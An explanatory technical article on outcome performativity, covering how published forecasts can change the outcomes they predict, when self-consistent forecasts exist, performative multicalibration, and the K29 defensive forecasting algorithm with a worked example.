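# Outcome performativity and performatively calibrated predictions

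## Forecasts that change outcomes but leave features alone

Outcome performativity is a setting in machine learning and statistics in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts but not the features it is based on. The usual example is an early-warning system of the kind many American school districts use to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating from high school. Districts give extra help to pupils with low estimates, and some of them graduate because of it. The help cannot change the past test scores or demographic details used to make the estimate. Kim and Perdomo (2023) named the setting in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* and used the school score as their leading example.

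The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes statements such as "I promise", which perform an act by being said (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Similarly, a forecast about a person can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A high predicted risk that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A high predicted risk of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

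Accuracy is an awkward standard for forecasts that change outcomes. If a school district correctly identifies pupils who are likely to drop out, and tutoring helps them graduate, the original scores look wrong. Kim and Perdomo describe a tension between forecasting outcomes reliably and steering people towards better ones, and most of the theory is an attempt to do both at once.

### How the data arise

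The mathematical model has three steps. A pupil's features, x, come from a fixed distribution D. The district then issues a prediction or takes a decision, ŷ, usually on the basis of x. Last comes the outcome y, which equals 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 otherwise:

x ~ D, then ŷ given x, then y ~ Bernoulli(p*(x, ŷ)).

A Bernoulli draw is the toss of a biased coin. Here the bias is p*(x, ŷ), the true probability that a pupil with features x graduates when the decision is ŷ. Kim and Perdomo call this function Nature. They assume the set of possible decisions is finite but don't restrict the form of p*, which may be too complicated to learn or even write down.

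Take a pupil who has a 0.6 chance of graduating without tutoring and a 0.8 chance with it. Those two numbers are p*(x, no tutoring) and p*(x, tutoring), and they stay put whatever the district does. The graduation rate in the district's records does not. If the district tutors half of all such pupils, 70% of them graduate; if it later tutors all of them, the figure moves to 80%, although the pupils are no different. In general

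P(y = 1 | x) = Σ p*(x, ŷ) · P(ŷ | x), summed over the decisions ŷ,

so a model fitted to features and outcomes alone has the old tutoring policy baked into it. This is the main practical reason to care about p*.

The prediction ŷ can be a decision, such as tutoring, or the published number itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the second version, in which the forecaster announces a number p between 0 and 1, and the distribution of the outcome may depend on x and p in any way, including abrupt jumps. A published number can also determine a decision. If the district tutors everyone who scores below 0.7, our pupil's announced 0.6 leads to tutoring and a true probability of 0.8. The reaction function g(p) gives the probability that results from announcing p. A forecast is self-consistent if g(p) = p, meaning that it is correct once its own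 effect is counted.

The idea dates from 2022, when two groups studied it separately. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, drew a causal diagram in which the features affect the prediction and the outcome, the prediction also affects the outcome, and neither affects the features. They asked when past data are enough to determine the expected outcome for someone with features x if the prediction is set to ŷ. For a yes-or-no outcome, this quantity is p*(x, ŷ). Kim and Perdomo, whose paper first circulated later that year, asked how to make good decisions with an imperfect approximation of it. Later sources differ slightly on whom to credit for the setting. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting such effects, credits Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, while Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*,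 credit that group with the model and Kim and Perdomo with the name.

### Two objects called a predictor

The literature uses "predictor" for two different things, and a reader who runs them together will misread most of the results.

A forecast, f(x), takes in a pupil's features and returns a single probability. The district publishes it or acts on it, which may change the outcome. (Perdomo also allows f(x) to be random, so that two pupils with the same features can receive different probabilities.) A response model, p̃(x, ŷ), approximates p*. It takes in the features and a decision, and returns the probability of the outcome under that decision. For the pupil above, a perfect response model returns 0.6 for no tutoring and 0.8 for tutoring.

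A forecast and a response model have different uses. Suppose the district tutors the pupil, and its forecast of 0.8 is exactly right. That number doesn't show whether tutoring helped, did nothing or did harm. The response model's two numbers, 0.6 without tutoring and 0.8 with it, do show this. The forecast and the model also affect pupils differently. Pupils respond to the tutoring they get or the score they see, whereas a response model influences them only through the decisions someone bases on it, and they need never see it.

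Those decisions come from a decision rule, h(x), which maps features to an action. Kim and Perdomo aim for a single response model from which anyone can compute a near-optimal decision rule for each of many objectives. They call this property performative omniprediction.

### Calibration when the forecast has no effect

The tools for judging forecasts come from the ordinary case, where the forecast does not affect the outcome. In that case, a forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, among all pupils given a probability v of graduating, a fraction v graduate. Formally, Pr[y = 1 | f(x) = v] = v.

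Calibration is a weaker requirement than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives every pupil at two schools, each with 100 pupils, a 0.7 chance of graduating. At the first school 90 graduate, and at the second 50 do. The forecast is perfectly calibrated because 140 of the 200 pupils, or 70%, graduate, but it is 0.2 too low for the first school and 0.2 too high for the second. A district that offered tutoring only to pupils with forecasts below 0.6 would offer it to nobody, even though half the pupils at the second school will not graduate.

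Multicalibration closes this gap. It requires the match between forecast and frequency to hold within every group G in a chosen collection as well as overall: Pr[y = 1 | f(x) = v, x in G] = v. Kim and Perdomo trace the notion to work from 2018 on fairness, where the worry was that a learning algorithm might serve the majority well and neglect everybody else. Perdomo puts it in a form that is easier to work with. Choose a collection C of test functions c(x, p), each a function of features and forecast. The forecast passes, up to a tolerance ε, if

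|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C.

Each test function gives weight to certain cases, and the forecast passes if the weighted errors y − p average close to zero. With the constant function c = 1, the errors at the two schools cancel and the forecast passes. With a function equal to 1 for pupils of the first school and 0 for the rest, the average over all 200 pupils is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1, so the forecast fails unless the tolerance is at least 0.1.

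The strength of the multicalibration guarantee therefore depends on the collection C. If C contains only the constant function, the guarantee is only that the average forecast equals the average outcome. If C contains every bounded function, f(x) must equal the true probability for each x. Useful collections are larger than the first and smaller than the second.

Outcome indistinguishability reaches the same result by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. For each pupil, the forecast p defines a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A test A(x, p, y) takes a pupil's features, forecast and outcome and returns a number. The forecast is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests if every test in the set has the same average on real outcomes as on simulated ones. At the two schools, a test that returns 1 for pupils who attend the first school and graduate,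 and 0 for everyone else, averages 90/200 = 0.45 on the real outcomes and 70/200 = 0.35 on the simulated ones. The gap is 0.1, the same as before.

When y is 0 or 1, any test can be written as A(x, p, 0) + y · c(x, p), where c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0). The first term is the same for real and made-up data, so it cancels. Since ỹ equals p on average, the remaining gap is E[c(x, p)(y − p)], which is the multicalibration error for the test function c. The two notions are therefore equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, and Perdomo uses the terms as synonyms.

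All this assumes that the forecast p does not affect the outcome y. When it does, one can still state the same condition, with y drawn from the distribution that the announced forecast produces. Perdomo calls a forecast that meets this condition performatively multicalibrated. It is far from obvious that such a forecast exists, because the outcome may move away from whatever the forecaster announces.

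### Losses, risk, stability and optimality

Machine learning usually states a goal as a loss, a number that the learner tries to minimize. In ordinary prediction, almost every loss is meant to make predictions match the outcome. When the prediction influences the outcome, a loss can also be chosen to favor certain outcomes. Kim and Perdomo contrast a forecasting loss, such as (ŷ − y)², with a steering loss, such as 1 − y, which ignores the prediction and is small when pupils graduate.

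Forecasting loss and steering loss can favor different predictions for the same pupil. Let ŷ = 0 stand for "will drop out", which triggers tutoring, and ŷ = 1 for "will graduate", which triggers nothing. If a pupil has a 0.8 chance of graduating with tutoring and a 0.6 chance without it, predicting dropout is wrong 80% of the time, so its expected forecasting loss is 0.8. Predicting graduation has an expected loss of only 0.4, so a district that cared only about accuracy would withhold the tutoring. The expected steering loss is 0.2 with tutoring and 0.4 without, so a district minimizing that loss would provide it.

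The performative risk of a rule h is its expected loss on the outcomes that it itself brings about:

PR(h) = E[ℓ(x, h(x), y)], where x ~ D and y ~ p*(x, h(x)).

The rule appears twice, once inside the loss and once in the distribution of y. Whether a rival gets the benefit of both places separates the two standard notions of a good rule. A rule h is performatively optimal within a class H if its risk is no higher than anyone else's, each judged on its own outcomes:

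PR(h) ≤ PR(h′) for every h′ in H.

It is performatively stable if no rival does better on the outcomes that h produced:

E[ℓ(x, h(x), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(x, h′(x), y)] for every h′ in H, with y ~ p*(x, h(x)) on both sides.

Without performative effects, stable and optimal prediction rules are the same, but with them a stable rule can be far from optimal. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a lender that charges high interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose the applicants are all alike, and 60% default at the high rate but only 10% at the low rate. A lender that predicts default for everyone is wrong 40% of the time. This rule is stable, because predicting repayment for those same borrowers would have been wrong 60% of the time. A lender that predicts repayment, and so charges the low rate, is wrong only 10% of the time. That rule is also stable, and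 it is the optimal one of the two. The first lender cannot learn this from its own records, because they only show what happens at the high rate.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show where such gains come from by splitting a new rule's risk into its loss on the old data and the change in that loss when the data respond. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. For the lender that switches from predicting default to predicting repayment, the sum is 0.1 = 0.6 + (0.1 − 0.6). The new rule does worse on the old data, but the borrowers' response lowers its loss by 0.5, which more than makes up the difference. Steering in this sense can happen under a pure forecasting loss, as it does here, where the lender gains accuracy by making its borrowers more predictable.

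The split also explains why stability is much easier to verify than optimality. A firm can collect data under its current rule, fit the best alternative to those data and check that the alternative does no better. To verify optimality, the firm would need to know the outcomes under rules that nobody has deployed. Stability doesn't distinguish between rules under the steering loss 1 − y. This loss doesn't depend on the prediction, so all rules score the same on any fixed set of outcomes, and every rule is stable.

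### What the setting leaves out

Outcome performativity is a restricted form of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In the general framework, deploying a model may change the joint distribution of features and outcomes through any mechanism. Kehrenberg and colleagues identify two restrictions that define outcome performativity: the distribution of features does not change, and the model affects a person's outcome only through its output for that person.

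The restriction on x rules out cases where people change their features to get a better score. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books because a model of pupils' success counts the books in the home. Such behaviour is studied as strategic classification. Its standard model is nearly the reverse of outcome performativity, because people choose new features by weighing a better score against the cost of the change, while the true outcome stays the same. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the two frameworks complementary. Real cases can involve both. When a bank deploys a credit model, high interest rates cause some defaults, and some applicants rearrange their finances to look safer. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predictions conditioned on the interest rate, in effect a response model, might deal with the defaults, but they consider the rearranged finances harder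 to fix.

The other restriction is that a forecast given to one person cannot affect another person's outcome. Route advice to drivers violates this. If a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, that road becomes slow, and each driver's travel time depends on the advice the other drivers received. The function p*(x, ŷ) cannot represent this because it does not include other people's forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their analysis and note that, with such spill-overs, changing one person's prediction has a different effect from replacing the whole model.

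The textbook example understates this problem in schools. Tutors are scarce, so a district that flags more pupils may have to give each of them less tutoring. The value 0.8 for a tutored pupil would then hold only at a certain caseload. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that Kim and Perdomo ignore this effect. Repeated scoring causes a similar problem. This year's tutoring improves this year's grades, which are features next year. The assumption of fixed features is therefore plausible for one score and one outcome, but much less so for a system that rescores the same pupils every year.

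In their review, Fybish and Susnjak distinguish concept shift, where the relation between features and outcomes changes, from covariate shift, where only the mix of features changes. Their example of concept shift is hospital follow-up care that prevents a readmission, and their example of covariate shift is a triage system that changes which patients turn up. Outcome performativity covers only concept shift.

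The restrictions make the problem tractable. In the general framework, as Kim and Perdomo point out, finding the performatively optimal rule can require trying every candidate. Kehrenberg and colleagues call outcome performativity a much easier case, because the effect of any rule can be worked out from the distribution of x and the probability of y given x and ŷ. With two possible decisions and a yes-or-no outcome, that probability amounts to two numbers per pupil, one for each decision. These can be hard to estimate from records, because a district that always tutors a certain kind of pupil has no record of how that kind of pupil fares without tutoring.

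## When a published forecast can still come true

In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic forecasts could not remain accurate once published. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, many economists at the time hoped to chart the course of the economy with new statistical methods. Morgenstern objected that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that invalidates the forecast. Suppose a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive next spring. Merchants hold back grain to sell it then, and the extra supply brings the price down.

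Morgenstern also thought economic data were too few and too varied for statistical induction, according to a blog post, *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics to Make Economic Forecasts* (2020). That problem would affect all forecasters, even if they never published their forecasts. His objection about publication applies even to a forecaster with perfect data and a perfect theory.

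He also thought the problem was peculiar to the social world, which philosophers later disputed. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, discusses Adolf Grünbaum's counterexample of an automatic fire-control system. A computer predicts that a missile will miss and sends it a correction, and the missile hits. The forecast changes the outcome without going through anyone's beliefs or expectations, so the problem can arise wherever a forecast has some way to affect the outcome.

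Two answers to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied market prices. Herbert Simon independently studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They concluded that if a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public one can be too, because the forecaster can allow for the public's reaction. This result assumes that the outcome stays within bounds and depends continuously on the forecast.

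### The fixed-point argument

For a yes-or-no event, some forecast comes true whenever the reaction function g maps the interval from 0 to 1 continuously to itself. The difference g(p) − p equals g(0) at p = 0, which cannot be negative, and g(1) − 1 at p = 1, which cannot be positive. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere on the interval, and at that point g(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a curve drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. The diagonal contains every forecast that comes true, and a curve drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch it.

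Suppose a concert would sell out with probability 0.2 if nobody published a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to that probability, because people hurry to buy tickets. If the published forecast is p, the probability of selling out is therefore g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The correct private forecast is 0.2, but publishing it raises the probability to 0.3, and publishing 0.3 instead raises it to 0.35. A published forecast is correct only if p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.4.

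A forecast can also defeat itself. Suppose a radio station announces the probability p that a bridge will jam this evening, and drivers who hear a high number take another route, so that the actual probability is g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. Announcing 0.9 lowers the probability to 0.18, and announcing 0.1 raises it to 0.82. The only correct forecast is 0.5, because g(p) − p decreases steadily and can cross zero only once. More generally, a self-defeating forecast, the kind that worried Morgenstern, has exactly one correct value as long as the reaction is continuous, while a self-fulfilling forecast can have several.

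Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several fixed points, which are forecasts that are correct once published. For example, an analyst might publish the probability that a bank will fail. If the actual probability of failure is plotted against the published one, the curve might start at 0.04 when the forecast is 0. Depositors ignore low forecasts, so the curve rises slowly, crosses the diagonal (where the two probabilities are equal) at 0.05 and then runs below it. Somewhere past a forecast of 0.3, depositors become alarmed and the curve climbs steeply, crossing the diagonal at 0.5 and again at 0.9 as it flattens out. The analyst would be right to publish 0.05, 0.5 or 0.9 for the same bank in the same condition, and the fixed-point argument does not favor any of the three.

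When there are more than two outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities and there is no single diagonal to cross. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the 1954 papers used, implies that any continuous map from the set of such lists to itself leaves at least one list unchanged. *Fixed points and free will*, an online essay, applies the theorem to one person who reads the probabilities of his own possible actions and then picks an action at random, perhaps with different probabilities. If the probabilities he uses depend continuously on the ones he reads, there is at least one list for which the two are the same.

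### What the forecaster has to know

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes what the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model would need to know to find it. The model is a set of simultaneous equations for the market in a typical commodity. A public forecast P changes what suppliers expect, so the price becomes a function R(P), and the forecaster looks for a P with R(P) = P. This requires knowing every equation, including how far suppliers believe the forecast.

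In the concert example, the correct forecast depends on how many people believe it. If half the audience ignores the forecast, each point of the forecast raises the true probability by only a quarter of a point, and the reaction function is 0.2 + 0.25p. A forecaster who assumes that everyone heeds the forecast publishes 0.4, but the true probability is then 0.3. A forecast of about 0.27 would have matched the true probability.

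Small forecast errors may also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild, based on a model of farm prices in which last year's prices shape this year's supply. If the public forecast is exactly right and the market meets certain stability conditions, price swings shrink and the price settles at equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium.

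Palacio-Vera's own model is more favorable to forecasters. It has "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If almost everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. In that case, the forecaster's main problem is credibility. Because both groups revise their expectations after each error, the model fits traffic, where the same crowd hears a forecast every day, better than it fits a single announcement.

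Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Other critics objected to the use of the theorem itself. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof does not answer the case against social prediction, because what he had to establish was not really mathematical. Simon replied in the same journal. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the physicist John Barrow made the more specific objection that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

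Both have a point, though Barrow's is too sweeping. Whether people react continuously is an empirical question that no theorem can settle. But the theorem requires g to be continuous, and g is a probability. The chance that someone buys a ticket can rise smoothly with the forecast, even though she ends up either buying or not. Barrow's objection does apply when a fixed rule turns the forecast into a yes-or-no decision.

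### A threshold with no correct forecast

Schools often have such a rule. Perdomo notes that counsellors commonly decide who gets extra attention by checking whether a predicted probability is below a fixed cut-off. Take a pupil who graduates with probability 0.8 if the school tutors her and 0.5 if it doesn't, and suppose the school tutors everyone with a forecast below 0.6. Then

g(p) = 0.8 if p < 0.6, and g(p) = 0.5 if p ≥ 0.6.

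No single forecast is correct here, even if the forecaster knows both probabilities and the school's rule exactly. Any forecast below 0.6 gets the student a tutor, and is then too low by more than 0.2. Any forecast of 0.6 or higher leaves her without one, and is too high by at least 0.1. The difference g(p) − p is above 0.2 for every p below the cut-off and −0.1 at the cut-off itself. It never equals zero because g is discontinuous at the cut-off.

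A self-consistent forecast can fail to exist only if the probability of the outcome jumps downward as the forecast rises. In a hospital, the probability may jump upward instead. Suppose doctors treat a patient if his forecast risk of death is below 0.7, and he then dies with probability 0.4. If the forecast is 0.7 or higher, they withdraw treatment, and he dies with probability 0.95. The forecasts 0.4 and 0.95 are both self-consistent.

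The same holds for any g that never decreases, however many jumps it has. Let s be the least upper bound of all forecasts p with p ≤ g(p). Each such p satisfies p ≤ g(p) ≤ g(s), so s ≤ g(s). Applying g to both sides gives g(s) ≤ g(g(s)). So g(s) is also one of these forecasts and cannot exceed s, and therefore g(s) = s.

A downward jump can also disappear when the forecaster looks at many schools together. Suppose the cut-offs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, every pupil is like ours, and the forecaster doesn't know which school a pupil attends. At a forecast of 0.62, the 40% of schools with a higher cut-off provide tutoring, and the overall graduation rate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. The forecast is right on average but wrong at every school, where the rate is either 0.8 or 0.5.

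### Announcing one of two numbers

A forecaster who faces a single cut-off can also get the average right by randomising. With 300 pupils like the one above, the forecaster could announce 0.599 for 100 of them, chosen at random, and 0.6 for the other 200. The school tutors the first 100, and about 80 of them graduate. It doesn't tutor the other 200, and about 100 of them graduate. In total, about 180 of the 300 pupils graduate, or 60%, which matches the average forecast to within a twentieth of a percentage point.

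To find the proportions, let q be the probability of announcing the lower number. The graduation rate is 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.3q, which equals 0.6 when q is one third. If the lower number is 0.6 − α, the average forecast is 0.6 − αq. This exactly equals the graduation rate if q = 0.1/(0.3 + α), which approaches one third as α shrinks. The method works for any downward jump across the diagonal. If g drops from a to b at a cut-off t, where a > t > b, the forecaster announces a number just under t with probability (t − b)/(a − b).

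Perdomo gives an example with a smaller jump, in which g(p) is p + 0.01 for p up to 0.5 and p − 0.01 above it, so every forecast is off by exactly one percentage point. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, the average forecast equals the average outcome.

Randomising works because the outcome depends on the number the school sees, not on the lottery behind it. If the school learned the lottery's odds and used them to allocate tutors, the calculations above would no longer apply. The lottery also means that one of two identical pupils can get a tutor while the other doesn't, purely because of the forecaster's random draw.

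### Stricter tests

The forecasts in this example are right on average, even though nobody receives a correct one. How serious this is depends on what a forecast has to get right, which performative multicalibration defines precisely. It keeps the ordinary condition, |E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test function c in the collection C, but y now follows the distribution that x and the announced p produce, so the forecast has to match outcomes that it has already influenced.

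The constant test only compares the average prediction with the average outcome. According to Perdomo, passing it alone gives the guarantee considered by Simon, and separately by Grunberg and Modigliani. They were forecasting a single aggregate figure, such as a price or a vote share, so there were no individual predictions to average. A forecaster who scores individual pupils can pass this test and still be wrong about every pupil.

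Adding tests that depend on x rules out some of these failures. The forecast of 0.62 for pupils at many schools passes the constant test. But with a function that equals 1 for pupils at the 40% of schools with higher cut-offs and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.62) = 0.072, so the forecast fails at any tolerance below 0.072.

Tests can also depend on the published forecast p. For example, a test can equal 1 when x is in a group G and p equals a value v, and 0 otherwise. It checks whether a fraction v of the pupils in G with forecast v graduate. Using one such test for each group and value gives multicalibration in its original form.

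If C is as large as possible and contains every bounded function, the forecast has to be self-consistent for almost every pupil. Let g(x, p) be the probability that a pupil with features x graduates after receiving the forecast p. One of the tests in C equals 1 whenever g(x, p) is above p and −1 whenever it is below. With this test every error counts as positive, so errors cannot cancel, and the condition becomes E|g(x, p) − p| ≤ ε. If ε is zero, g(x, p) must equal p with probability 1.

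No forecast can meet this requirement for the tutored pupil, since every announcement is off by at least 0.1. The lottery is off by 0.133 on average (0.2 a third of the time and 0.1 otherwise), which is worse than the 0.1 error of a constant forecast of 0.6. But the constant forecast's error is always in the same direction, so it fails the constant test, which the lottery passes.

Between the two extremes are the tests that are continuous in p, which give nearly equal weight to nearly equal forecasts. With the lower number at 0.6 − α and a one-third chance of announcing it, the average for a test c is

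(1/3) · c(0.6 − α) · (0.2 + α) − (2/3) · c(0.6) · 0.1.

If c is continuous, the first term approaches c(0.6)/15 as α shrinks. The second term is exactly c(0.6)/15, so the difference goes to zero and the test cannot separate the pupils whose forecasts were too low from those whose forecasts were too high. A test that jumps at the cut-off can separate them. For example, if c equals 1 below 0.6 and 0 from 0.6 upward, the second term is zero and the average stays above 1/15, or about 0.067, no matter how small α is.

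The forecaster has to choose α after seeing the tests, because for any fixed α, a continuous function that falls from 1 to 0 between 0.6 − α and 0.6 detects the lottery just as the jump does. In his introduction, Perdomo says that the forecast in his own example passes all bounded tests, but his formal theorem covers only tests that are continuous in p. His proof keeps the test fixed and shrinks the gap between the two numbers. For a finite collection of these continuous tests, he shows that a suitable forecast always exists, whatever the shape of g, and that algorithms can find one from data.

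School records would show the same contrast. An analyst who checks calibration by putting all forecasts between 0.55 and 0.65 in one bin finds an average forecast of 0.6 and a graduation rate of 60%. If the analyst splits that bin at 0.6, the graduation rate is 80% for pupils with forecasts just under 0.6 and 50% for pupils with forecasts of 0.6.

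## Learning a forecast that stays calibrated after publication

Knowing that a suitable forecast exists doesn't much help a school district that can't predict how its counsellors will react to one. The district can publish a forecast for a pupil and see whether she graduates, but it never sees what would have happened if it had published a different number. The 1954 papers proved that correct public forecasts exist but, as Perdomo points out, didn't show how to find them. His solution uses algorithms for forecasting against an adversary, a problem that looks harder.

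### Forecasting against an adversary

In online forecasting, a forecaster and an adversary play T rounds. In round t the forecaster commits to a rule f_t, which turns any set of features into a forecast. The adversary sees the rule, picks features x_t, reads off the forecast p_t = f_t(x_t), and only then picks the outcome y_t. The forecaster sees the outcome and may change the rule for the next round. An algorithm is online multicalibrated for a collection C of test functions if, whatever the adversary does,

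|Σ c(x_t, p_t)(y_t − p_t)| ≤ Regret(T) for every c in C,

where the sum runs over all rounds and Regret(T) grows more slowly than T. The average error per round therefore shrinks to zero.

A school has much less freedom than an adversary. It sees the forecast p and decides whether to tutor the pupil, who then graduates with some probability g(x, p). An adversary could produce the same outcomes by drawing features at random and tossing a coin with bias g(x_t, p_t). A guarantee that holds against every adversary therefore also holds for the school, and the forecaster doesn't need to know g.

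The adversary here must see the forecast before choosing the outcome. Many calibration algorithms, starting with Foster and Vohra's (1998), randomise the forecast so that the adversary has to choose without knowing it. Publishing the forecast removes this protection. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, consider an agent who reads the forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, so no procedure can be calibrated in the strict sense, which compares forecast and frequency separately at each forecast value.

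Foster and Hart argue that the strict sense is too demanding, because it judges days with a forecast of 29.99% separately from days with a forecast of 30.01%. Their alternative, smooth calibration, pools nearby forecasts using weights that change gradually with the forecast. They prove that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration even if the agent knows the forecast in advance. Against the contrary agent, for example, the forecaster can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Their original proof is long, but *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a simple one.

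The test functions have to be continuous in p, as they did for the lottery at the school's cut-off, because no algorithm can pass every discontinuous test against an adversary who sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

### The K29 algorithm

*Defensive forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a simple algorithm, K29, that has the required guarantee. The method starts from a law of probability that good forecasts should satisfy, such as that errors average out, and chooses each forecast so that the law holds whatever happens next. Most other forecasting methods start from an assumption about how outcomes arise. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as bookkeeping, in which each forecast corrects past mistakes.

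The forecaster first chooses a kernel, k((x, p), (x′, p′)), a function that measures how similar two cases are, where a case consists of a person's features and a forecast. In round t, the forecaster considers each candidate forecast p and computes

S_t(p) = Σ k((x_t, p), (x_i, p_i)) · (y_i − p_i), summed over the past rounds i < t.

Each past error counts in proportion to its similarity to the present case. If S_t(p) is positive, past forecasts in cases like this one were too low on balance, and if it is negative they were too high. The forecaster then follows three steps:

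1. If S_t(1) ≥ 0, announce 1.
2. Otherwise, if S_t(0) ≤ 0, announce 0.
3. Otherwise S_t is positive at 0 and negative at 1. The kernel is continuous in p, so S_t crosses zero somewhere in between. Find a crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval, and announce it.

Whichever step applies, the announced forecast satisfies

(y − p_t) · S_t(p_t) ≤ 0 for every outcome y between 0 and 1.

If the forecast is 1, then y − 1 is at most zero and S_t(1) is at least zero. If the forecast is 0, the signs are reversed. At a crossing point the product is zero.

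The inequality can be read as a statement about bets. Suppose a sceptic looks at the record and stakes S_t(p_t) on the outcome being higher than the forecast, so he gains S_t(p_t)(y − p_t). By the inequality, he makes no money in any round. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (2005) presents K29 this way, as a strategy that stops the sceptic's capital from growing.

The search in step 3 takes little computation, because twenty halvings locate the crossing point to within a millionth. Perdomo notes that a close approximation is good enough, since the error adds only a constant to the final bound. Vovk's later paper *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* (2007) uses a variant called K29*, which finds its forecasts by the same kind of search.

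### Six forecasts by hand

With no features and the kernel 1 + pp′, the sum is a straight line, S_t(p) = A + Bp, where A is the total of the past errors and B is the total of each past error multiplied by its forecast. For example, the first five outcomes might be 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1.

| Round | S_t(p) | Forecast | Outcome | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
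| 2 | −1 − p | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −p | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 − p | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | −2p | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | | | |

With no past errors, S_1 is zero everywhere, so any forecast would work in round 1. The forecaster picks 1 because it checks that end of the interval first. In round 4, S_4(1) is zero, so the forecast is again 1. Round 6 is the first where neither end qualifies, since S_6(1) = −1 and S_6(0) = 1. The line between them crosses zero at 0.5, so the forecast is 0.5.

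All five completed forecasts were as wrong as possible, but their errors add up to only 1 because misses in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

An even simpler kernel, equal to 1 for every pair, checks only the overall average. S_t then doesn't depend on p, so every forecast is 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht show that, if ties go to 0, the forecaster repeats the last outcome. This crude method keeps the average forecast within 1/T of the average outcome, so passing such a weak test is little evidence that the forecasts are good.

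### Why the errors grow only as the square root of T

A kernel is an inner product of two feature vectors, k((x, p), (x′, p′)) = ⟨Φ(x, p), Φ(x′, p′)⟩. For the kernel 1 + pp′, the feature vector is Φ(p) = (1, p). Let v_t = (y_t − p_t) Φ(x_t, p_t) be the error vector in round t, and let R_t be the sum of the error vectors through round t. In the example, R_5 = (1, −2), the last values of A and B in the table.

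Expanding the square gives

‖R_t‖² = ‖R_{t−1}‖² + 2(y_t − p_t) · S_t(p_t) + ‖v_t‖².

The middle term appears because the inner product of R_{t−1} with Φ(x_t, p_t) is S_t(p_t). The forecaster chose p_t to make that term zero or negative, so the squared length of R grows by at most ‖v_t‖² per round. If no feature vector is longer than M, then ‖v_t‖ ≤ M as well, and after T rounds

‖R_T‖² ≤ M²T, or ‖R_T‖ ≤ M√T.

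If the middle term were not controlled, the length could grow in proportion to T, as it would if the forecaster always announced 0 and the event always happened. K29 prevents this by making each new error perpendicular to the accumulated error or partly opposed to it.

In the example, the squared length after rounds 1 to 5 is 2, 1, 2, 4 and 5, while the running sum of ‖v_t‖² is 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. In round 6 the forecast is at a crossing point, so the middle term is zero and the squared length rises from 5 to 5.3125 whichever outcome occurs.

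The bound on R covers many test functions at once. If a test is a weighted sum of the entries of Φ, with weight vector w, its total error is ⟨w, R_T⟩, which is at most ‖w‖M√T. For a finite collection C of tests, the forecaster can use the tests as the entries of Φ. If every test takes values between −1 and 1, then M² is at most |C|, the number of tests, and each test's total error is at most √(T|C|).

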